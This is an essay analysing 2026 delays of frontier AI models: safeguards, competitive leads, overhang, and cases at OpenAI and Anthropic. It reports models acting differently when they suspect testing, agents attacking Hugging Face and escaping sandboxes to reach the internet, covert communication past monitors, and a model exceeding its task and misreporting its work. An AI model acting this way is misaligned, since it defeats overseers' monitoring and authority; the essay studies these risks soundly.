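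A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, which makes the improved alignment scores harder to trust. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

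OpenAI reports that among the coding tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is reassuring, but the comparison can filter out awareness of being tested only when a model writes it down, and Astra tends to write down less.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, also on LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. Two tests of similar behaviour support caution, because Astra's perfect score on the first did not carry over to the second. In the first, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra never did. In the second, AISI built a simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left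 open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell what it would have done in reality.

### How fast the danger grows

Waiting for safeguards to improve is worthwhile only if they improve faster than the danger grows. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, the tasks become about a quarter longer in six weeks and 2.7 times as long in six months. The effort needed to defeat the safeguards of the two models AISI tested grew 40-fold in six months, but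 this does not prove that safeguards are improving faster than the danger grows, because the two figures measure very different things.

A finished model does not become more capable while its developer withholds it, so safety work during the delay brings its safeguards closer to what its capabilities require. But attackers can use newer AI models to look for weaknesses, and defences that were adequate at the start of the delay may not be adequate at the end.

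If the developer has not yet trained the model, the model that the safeguards must handle can change too, because researchers may find more powerful designs during the delay. Some designs make oversight harder. Astra, for example, uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But a developer that adopted such a design during a delay could lose more oversight than its safety work had gained.

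Fast growth in capabilities also makes tests obsolete. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow.

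The network had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. It does show that if a developer's condition for ending a delay relies on a particular test of dangerous capabilities, that test may no longer distinguish between models by the time the delay ends.

### Safeguards with and without a foreseeable date

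Classifiers, weight security and monitoring are engineering projects that a company can plan and staff. Most of the evidence that these safeguards can improve within weeks comes from the companies' own accounts. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, set up highly restricted computing clusters and begun moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. Readers cannot tell from the number of repairs how many problems remain or whether a skilled thief would now fail.

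OpenAI's monitoring gives a clearer idea of how long safeguards take. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By Astra's release in September, OpenAI was monitoring all of the model's work with tools, including during training and testing. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met the standards it considers necessary for more capable systems. A developer can estimate when classifiers, weight security and monitoring will be in place more easily than it can predict when they will be good enough.

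No such date exists for assurance that a highly capable model is aligned, because nobody yet knows what evidence would provide it. Counting failures in tests is not enough. In one set of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. By a standard statistical rule, a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 6,700 would still fit that result. A developer would need about 30,000 simulated years without a catastrophe to show, through testing alone, that the yearly chance of one was below 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for a member of the public. Even that would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognised a simulation.

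Some failures have no test. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may be new, or may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark. They propose training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, but this is a research idea and not yet a safeguard.

A developer that waits for proof of alignment therefore cannot say whether it will wait for months or decades, and its delay may turn into abandonment. It could instead set a condition it can check, such as a minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI has moved towards this by saying it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It did not give a number for this limit in Astra's system card.

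### Whether the work needs the finished model

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, which would favour delaying release rather than training. A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues gives this some support. They asked agents running Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training.

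In about 60 hours, the agents tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The comparison probably overstates how well the agents did, because they had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. They needed the checkpoint to test their ideas, but not the finished model. A developer could therefore pause partway through training, when it has a working model to study but has not yet trained it further or given it wide access to the company's systems.

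Astra shows the danger of relying on measurements of an earlier model. Control over its reasoning grew markedly during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. This had not happened in earlier models, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Researchers who had studied only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had little reason to expect it. Classifiers also need testing with the new model. AISI warns that an attacker may be able to communicate with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitor does not understand.

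Other work has to come before training. Security cannot protect weights that somebody has already stolen, and changing a model's original training data requires training it again. Anthropic is improving its data and training environments during its delay, and it assesses whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them. Some alignment research can also begin early, because methods that agents found on small models worked on larger ones. The larger models were still much weaker than frontier models, so the methods would need testing again.

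The evidence therefore supports one delay before training, for security and data, and another before internal use and release, for alignment audits and attempts to break the safeguards. Even a short second delay could improve the testing considerably. IANS reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before letting new models that advance its capabilities help build their successors. That would give outside testers more than four times as long as Apollo had with Astra, and enough time for five consecutive 60-hour runs like the one on Claude Opus 4.8. Fourteen days would probably be too short to study failures that appear only after a model has worked for several days, because researchers would have to repeat those experiments many times.

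## What a delay buys when other developers continue

Better safeguards on one company's model do not make its rivals' models any safer. A delay could still help everyone if it postponed the date at which anybody has dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, simulated this for the measures in Amodei's November essay. They include waiting periods of the kind Anthropic plans to try before new models help build their successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these results:

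| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
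| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The first row assumes that all other research continues, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay. The 14-day figures assume that developers keep observing the waiting period throughout the phase in which AI increasingly improves itself. For the longer waiting period, the simulation starts the rule in January 2027 and applies it to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. He also warns that these medians come from wide distributions.

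How much such delays matter depends on how much time is left before AI research is fully automated. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. If it were a year away, a two-month delay would extend the remaining time by a sixth, a two-week delay by 4 per cent, and a delay of two or three days by less than 1 per cent.

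### Why six weeks shrink to three days

Pretraining, the first stage of training, is only one way a company's models improve. While Anthropic waits, its researchers can still look for better algorithms and train existing models further. The run that starts in January will also benefit from whatever they have learned since November.

Suppose research makes training ten times as efficient each year. A company that delayed a run by six weeks would get about 30 per cent more training from the same chips. A run that would have taken 90 days in November would reach the same level in about 69, so the company would finish three weeks late rather than six. Progress on its other models could further reduce the delay's effect on its overall capabilities.

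A waiting period works differently, because it slows the research itself. Suppose an older model doubles the pace of research and a new one triples it. During a 14-day wait, the researchers do the equivalent of 28 days of unaided work rather than 42. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 14 days in just under five, so the wait sets them back by about five days. In general, the setback is

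*w* × (1 − *a*/*b*)

where *w* is the length of the wait, *a* the speed of research with the older model and *b* the speed with the new one.

Three such waits would add up to the two weeks in the table. If later models sped up research more, from five times its unaided pace to ten times, each wait would add seven days of delay. The effect on the second milestone is larger partly because developers have waited more often by then and go without more help during each wait.

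*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a compatible result by a different method. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. If computing power grows at half its former rate, so does the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months would become 8.4 months. Starting one training run late does not change the growth of computing power, so it should have little lasting effect in this model either. However, the model excludes the possibility that AI systems keep accelerating their own software research without more chips, and a waiting period would slow that feedback.

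### How far ahead the cautious developer is

Suppose a developer is *m* months ahead of its nearest rival and delays by *d* months. If the rival keeps its pace, the new capability arrives later by the smaller of *m* and *d*. A developer that leads by two months and waits for ten therefore postpones the capability by two months, and one that isn't in the lead does not postpone it at all.

Leads over other American companies are short. The median model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks, so a delay much longer than Anthropic's six weeks would usually outlast the lead. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the company's motives, quotes Amodei as writing that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

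The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download, is somewhat longer. Epoch AI estimated it at four months in May 2026, and AISI estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks in July. In September, Mozilla estimated three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites an Epoch AI comparison in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

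Most of these figures compare publicly available models, but companies also have better ones they have not released. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead.

A lead of a given number of months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes unreleased models.

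### What Chinese developers gain by following

The formula assumes that a rival keeps its pace when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they depend on American work. They can train on answers from American models, a practice called distillation, and buy training data months after American developers do, at a much lower price. They may also learn from published research, leaks and theft.

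Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Based on past trends, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, but that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely.

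This estimate rests on thin evidence, including distillation experiments by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Several of China's leading companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic agrees that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back and that distillation helps them keep up, but it competes with those developers and favours stricter export controls.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar estimate for a complete American halt. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it puts the present American lead at about four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up because it would have fewer new models and algorithms to copy. That implies Chinese progress would fall to roughly half its current pace.

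Holding back releases might reduce the lead even less. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies keep building models but release each one six months later. They would still have the models internally, while Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably stay the same and might even widen. If the companies instead gave up computing power, they would lose some of their lead but probably not all of it. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about three months.

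If Anthropic held back a model for six months while OpenAI released an equivalent, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's. ChinaTalk's argument therefore supports a rule for every leading American company much better than a delay by one company alone.

ChinaTalk also discusses defences that could make distillation harder even without a delay. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other measures, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that reduction lasts, delaying a release would deny Chinese developers less than it used to. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and a model's actions in coding tasks remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

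The AI Futures Project also argues that slowing development while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead when models become superhuman. Suppose a company is seven months ahead and has a 30 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, which would wipe out its lead. Its average lead is then 4.9 months. If it gives up six weeks of that lead to improve security and cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, its average lead rises to about 5.1 months. If the six weeks of security work set it back only two or three days, as in the simulation, its average lead is 6.2 months.

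Governments can also lengthen the lead by slowing competitors. In November 2026 the American government began to require licences for overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a small amount of advanced computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals supply about a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models. It estimates that the rule would add six months to the lead, but doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

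### Whether progress leaps ahead after a pause

Critics of pauses use "overhang" to mean the chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause. These could cause the unusually large jump afterwards that Bostrom fears. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, restricting the computing power used for training leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or fails because someone evades it, and if progress can then return most of the way to where it would have been.

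Anthropic's delay probably meets both conditions. The company can begin training as soon as it is satisfied, and the simulation implies that it would recover all but two or three of the 42 days. But the resulting jump would be small, because the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows by only about a quarter in six weeks. After a year-long pause with a complete catch-up, that length would jump to about seven times what it was before.

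Even then, capabilities would only return to the level they would have reached without the pause. The overhang makes the change more abrupt, but people would still have had a year of less exposure to dangerous models. The pause would do net harm only if the abrupt change did more damage than that year of preparation and safety work prevented. This could happen if the only useful safety work requires newer models, but a year of building defences or improving security would still be useful.

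An earlier overhang suggests that unused resources can drive very fast growth, though not immediately. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and vast amounts of text were available for training. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, doubling about every five months. Companies had to buy chips and build data centres first, whereas after a pause they could use chips they already had.

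The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder". It thinks the problem is worse for an international agreement than for a pause by one country, because an agreement could last much longer and leave more chips idle. One of its domestic proposals would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers. This would keep the chips earning money, but a company could presumably switch many of them back to research once the rule ended. The rule would therefore reduce the waste more than the overhang.

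A gradual restart directly addresses the first of AI Impacts' conditions. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limits that rise over time instead of a complete stop, partly because nobody knows exactly which period would benefit most from extra time. It argues that a pause that ends before that period may not lengthen it and could shorten it.

### How long the protection lasts

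Once a rival offers an equivalent model, the value of further waiting depends on the danger the delay is meant to prevent. If a developer is holding back a model because it could help hackers, the delay no longer stops them once they can get the same help elsewhere. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese AI companies publish their best models for anyone to download, and expects a Chinese equivalent of Mythos within months of the original. The original developer's classifiers and monitoring would have no effect on what people do with that equivalent.

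Waiting is still useful against dangers that come from the developer's own model, such as its escape from the developer's computers. Suppose five developers each have a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 4.9 per cent. If one developer waits until its own model's risk is 0.2 per cent, it removes four-fifths of the risk it controls, but the total risk to the public falls by only about a sixth, to 4.1 per cent.

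Competition may also end a delay before the safeguards are ready. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that each week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. It adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A developer with such a clause could end its delay because of a rival's release, even if its own safeguards weren't ready.

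The time before rivals catch up is most valuable if somebody uses it to prepare. Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. A developer that withholds a model from everyone also withholds it from defenders. It could instead delay general release but let trusted security teams use the model to find and repair weaknesses. Those repairs would still protect people after an equivalent model appeared.

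Suppose another developer will release an equivalent model in six months. If defenders need four months to make their repairs, a four-month delay is enough, provided they have access to the original model from the start. If they need eight months, they will be exposed for the last two months, however long the original developer waits. The current lead may be long enough for software repairs, but defences that require new medicines, equipment or laws may take longer.

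In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose increasing the American lead over China and using the extra time to manage risks. They also want governments to speed up technologies that help society withstand disruption from AI, which would be useful even if fully automated AI research arrived later than expected. They are not certain that deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm.

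It is highly uncertain how much a lead of about a year could achieve. In an illustration by the AI Futures Project, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Requiring safety cases while keeping the United States ahead of China reduces the chance to about 40 per cent. Although these numbers are invented, they illustrate the group's view that domestic delay is useful but far from sufficient. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

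### When only one developer gives up

If a developer gives up a model for good, its rivals still finish theirs, and the capability arrives *m* months later than it otherwise would have. Waiting *m* months would have delayed it by the same amount. Unless rivals change their behaviour, giving up the model improves safety further only by removing the risk that the model would still have carried after the wait.

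If one of the five developers above waits, the combined risk falls from 4.9 to 4.1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent if it gives up the model for good. Giving up the model lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points more than waiting does, but the developer loses the model's entire benefit and has no comparable model to offer defenders when the other developers' models arrive. That loss is easier to justify if waiting would leave the developer's own risk high.

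Rivals might change their behaviour, though the direction is disputed. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull the industry towards safer practices. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. This influence weakens when a company is not in the lead, but he thinks it does not disappear. A developer that waits and falls to second place could therefore keep some influence, while one that leaves the frontier altogether would probably lose most of it.

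Amodei also accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. If he is right, giving up could slow rivals by removing a competitor they feel they must match. Neither man has measured the effect on rivals, and Amodei's evidence is largely his own experience with recruits.

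In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against campaigns for companies to stop unilaterally. Alexander wants a worldwide pause but thinks attempts to get one will probably fail. If they do, he expects safety to depend partly on whether companies that take alignment seriously are still at the frontier. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who resign and explain why can change public opinion.

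Alexander's argument is weaker against a delay, because a company that waits can still return if the race continues. Mowshowitz's argument also has some force against a delay, because a company that plans to resume has not told the world that the technology is too dangerous to build. The company would give a stronger warning if it publicly tied its return to a condition it might really fail to meet, rather than to a fixed date.

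The effect would be much larger if every American developer gave up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the frontier would stay roughly where it was for about a year, until Chinese developers reached it. They would then have to make discoveries without an American leader to follow, and Mowshowitz doubts that they would push the frontier much further. But if they did, the United States would have no newer models of its own to respond with.

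## Delays that AI developers have made, 2019 to 2026

Individual developers have delayed models several times, but nobody can observe what would happen if every American developer gave up frontier models. The table lists the main delays. In each case, the company that made the model also decided when, or whether, it was ready to go ahead.

| Case | Stage held back | Trigger | Condition for going ahead | Length |
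|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full version | Fear of fake news and spam | None fixed in advance | Almost nine months |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Release | Unfinished safety tests | Completing the tests | About three weeks |
| Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | General release | Hacking ability | Stronger cyber safeguards | About four months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training | Attack on Hugging Face | New security requirements | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs |
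| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Release | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Confidence in the safeguards | A few weeks, then restricted access |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use | A model reached the internet | Additional safeguards | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | Model exceeded its instructions | None published | Never released |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Pretraining | No single incident | Satisfactory progress on safety | At least six weeks |
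| Other new Anthropic models, 2026 | General release | Weak misuse classifiers | Better classifiers | Unknown |
| One Anthropic model, 2026 | Full internal use | Unfinished tests and controls | Stronger monitoring and controls | Unknown |
| Future Anthropic models | Use in building their successors | Completion of training | Passage of time | 14 days |

The two delays before 2026 affected only release. Several later delays affect training or the company's own use of a model, because models had begun to do damage before customers could use them.

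### GPT-2 and OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The smallest version had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released the middle two in May and August, and the largest in November. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the research team that built GPT-2, as Tech Trenches points out.

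Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing GPT-2's text was and how well software could detect it. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need one. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

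The delay had also become much less effective by August, when two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of similar size that they had trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original more than two months later.

In July 2025, a few days before OpenAI was due to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. His main reason was that nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

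Before releasing the open-weight model, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking, to learn what an attacker might do with the weights. That version stayed below OpenAI's High danger level, so the company released the model. This is close to the ideal case for the option value of waiting, because the release was irreversible, the delay was short and the test could have changed the decision. It would be stronger evidence if the model had failed the test, because outsiders would then have learned whether OpenAI would act on a bad result.

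### Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. Amodei gave these dates on X on 21 October, while defending his company's safety record against a critic. Constantin (2026) writes in *I take responsibility* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models before June, and that Anthropic opened them to everyone once it had stronger cyber safeguards.

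This was the longest delay of 2026. Amodei concedes that it probably used up much of the company's lead, but he gives no figure for lost revenue. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If so, a four-month delay could use up most of the profitable period.

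Anthropic's accounts suggest that the company could afford the Mythos delay. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. He considers this poor growth by Anthropic's standards and suggests that the causes were customers' dislike of several Opus models, concerns about how Fable retains data, and strong competition from Astra. He does not mention the delay, though revenue might still have grown faster without it.

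Amodei claims that many companies used the four months when Anthropic held back Mythos to strengthen their systems before such a capable hacking tool became widely available, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The claim is plausible, since the partners had the model and most attackers did not. But Amodei, as Anthropic's CEO, has an interest in making it, and a count of the weaknesses the partners repaired would be better evidence.

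Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got around the restriction and gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. Postponing training, as Anthropic did later in the year, avoids this risk.

Constantin notes that by October Anthropic thought a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security weaknesses. The four-month delay therefore seems to have ended before a comparable Chinese model appeared. A one-year delay would have continued well after attackers had an alternative.

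### OpenAI's pause in August and the restricted release of Astra

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it used the time to isolate its training systems better, control their network connections, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept some larger reinforcement learning runs on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements.

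On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards.

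The August case is unusual because OpenAI had written down the trigger before meeting it. This kind of trigger also puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, since OpenAI could act once its tests no longer ruled out that Astra was dangerous, without first having to show that it was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

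Each training run or test involving Astra could restart once OpenAI had moved it to an environment that met the new security standard. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, and many other jobs stayed on hold. Unlike a complete stop, this arrangement does not halt the research needed to end the delay.

OpenAI has not said what the pause cost. Fortune reports that, according to the company, its new controls increase the computing needed for some parts of training by about 20 per cent on average. The controls include using more AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. They could soon delay OpenAI more than the pause did. If a stage of training needs 20 per cent more computing and the company has no spare chips, work that used to take 70 days would take 84. The extra 14 days are as long as the pause, and they would recur with every further 70 days of such work.

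Astra's release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", according to an OpenAI spokesperson, partly because of the pause and partly because the company spent more time on safety. When the release began in September, OpenAI gave only a small group access to Astra's full hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the American government and companies in a trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the companies. Ordinary customers received a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

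A restricted release gives defenders access to a model sooner but makes everyone else wait longer. OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra once it was confident that the model would help defenders while limiting misuse, and it left the required level of confidence to its own judgment. The staged release of GPT-2 was similar, but OpenAI could not recover GPT-2 weights that people had downloaded, whereas it can withdraw access to Astra.

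### The pause in September

Despite the August work, another failure occurred in September, when an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also found its agents exceeding their instructions in other ways, such as by visiting government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

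OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had assigned teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them.

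OpenAI repaired the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed. Its agents had not found a route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. This 11-day delay is the clearest case of a developer using a delay to learn something that changed its actions. The result is also alarming because some of the flaws had probably been present during earlier training.

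The agents' search may have missed flaws that a more capable model could find, and a company that tests its barriers with its own models learns little about more capable attackers. OpenAI's condition mentioned only confidence and additional safeguards, so almost any serious repair could have satisfied it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell slightly short on staying within its authorised task and on accurately telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the trade-off behind the decision, between a lazy model that stops at the first obstacle and one that keeps going but may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

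The fault was therefore closely related to the improvement OpenAI wanted. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests would do little about it, because the model may carry out a harmless request in the wrong way. Correcting this probably requires more training, which produces a different model.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier version as scrapped, but OpenAI had reportedly kept the GPT-6.1 base model for further training. If OpenAI built the new model from that base, it gave up the earlier product but only delayed most of its benefit.

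Customers lost little, because they went without GPT-6.1 Astra's improvements for only a few weeks and then got a newer model. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), that model scored 5.2 per cent higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, for less than a third of the cost. When a company updates its models every couple of months, abandoning one version affects customers about as much as a short delay. In ALARP terms, abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to substituting a safer design than to ending an activity.

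It is harder to say whether the substitute is safer overall. InfoCity reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public model, High in its ability to speed up AI development. The model also broke into AISI's Zero Energy network every time. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. But even if GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its instructions better than GPT-6.1 did, it may be more dangerous when it fails or when somebody defeats its safeguards.

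### How Anthropic weakened its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The company promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

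Anthropic's old promise to pause depended only on the state of its own safeguards, while the new one also depends on the position of its rivals. Suppose three companies are level with one another and each believes its safeguards are inadequate. The old rule would require each company to pause whatever the others did, but the new rule would require none of them to pause, because none has a significant lead.

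Anthropic argues that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if others went ahead without strong protections (Axios quotes part of this argument). The argument has some force where a rival's model could do the same harm. But a rival's progress is a poor reason to continue if the danger is that the company's own model escapes.

The change removed Anthropic's obligation to delay models, but the company still delayed them. It was already withholding Mythos when the new policy took effect, and continued to do so until June. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. That conclusion was too strong, because a month later Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally delaying its next model, though the delay was only six weeks.

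### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In the best-known of the November measures, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic is moving employees to safety projects from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models. Without the transfer, those employees would have kept making models more capable during the delay.

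Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That fairly describes the commercial risk to the company, but the AI Futures Project's simulation estimates that the world gains only two or three days.

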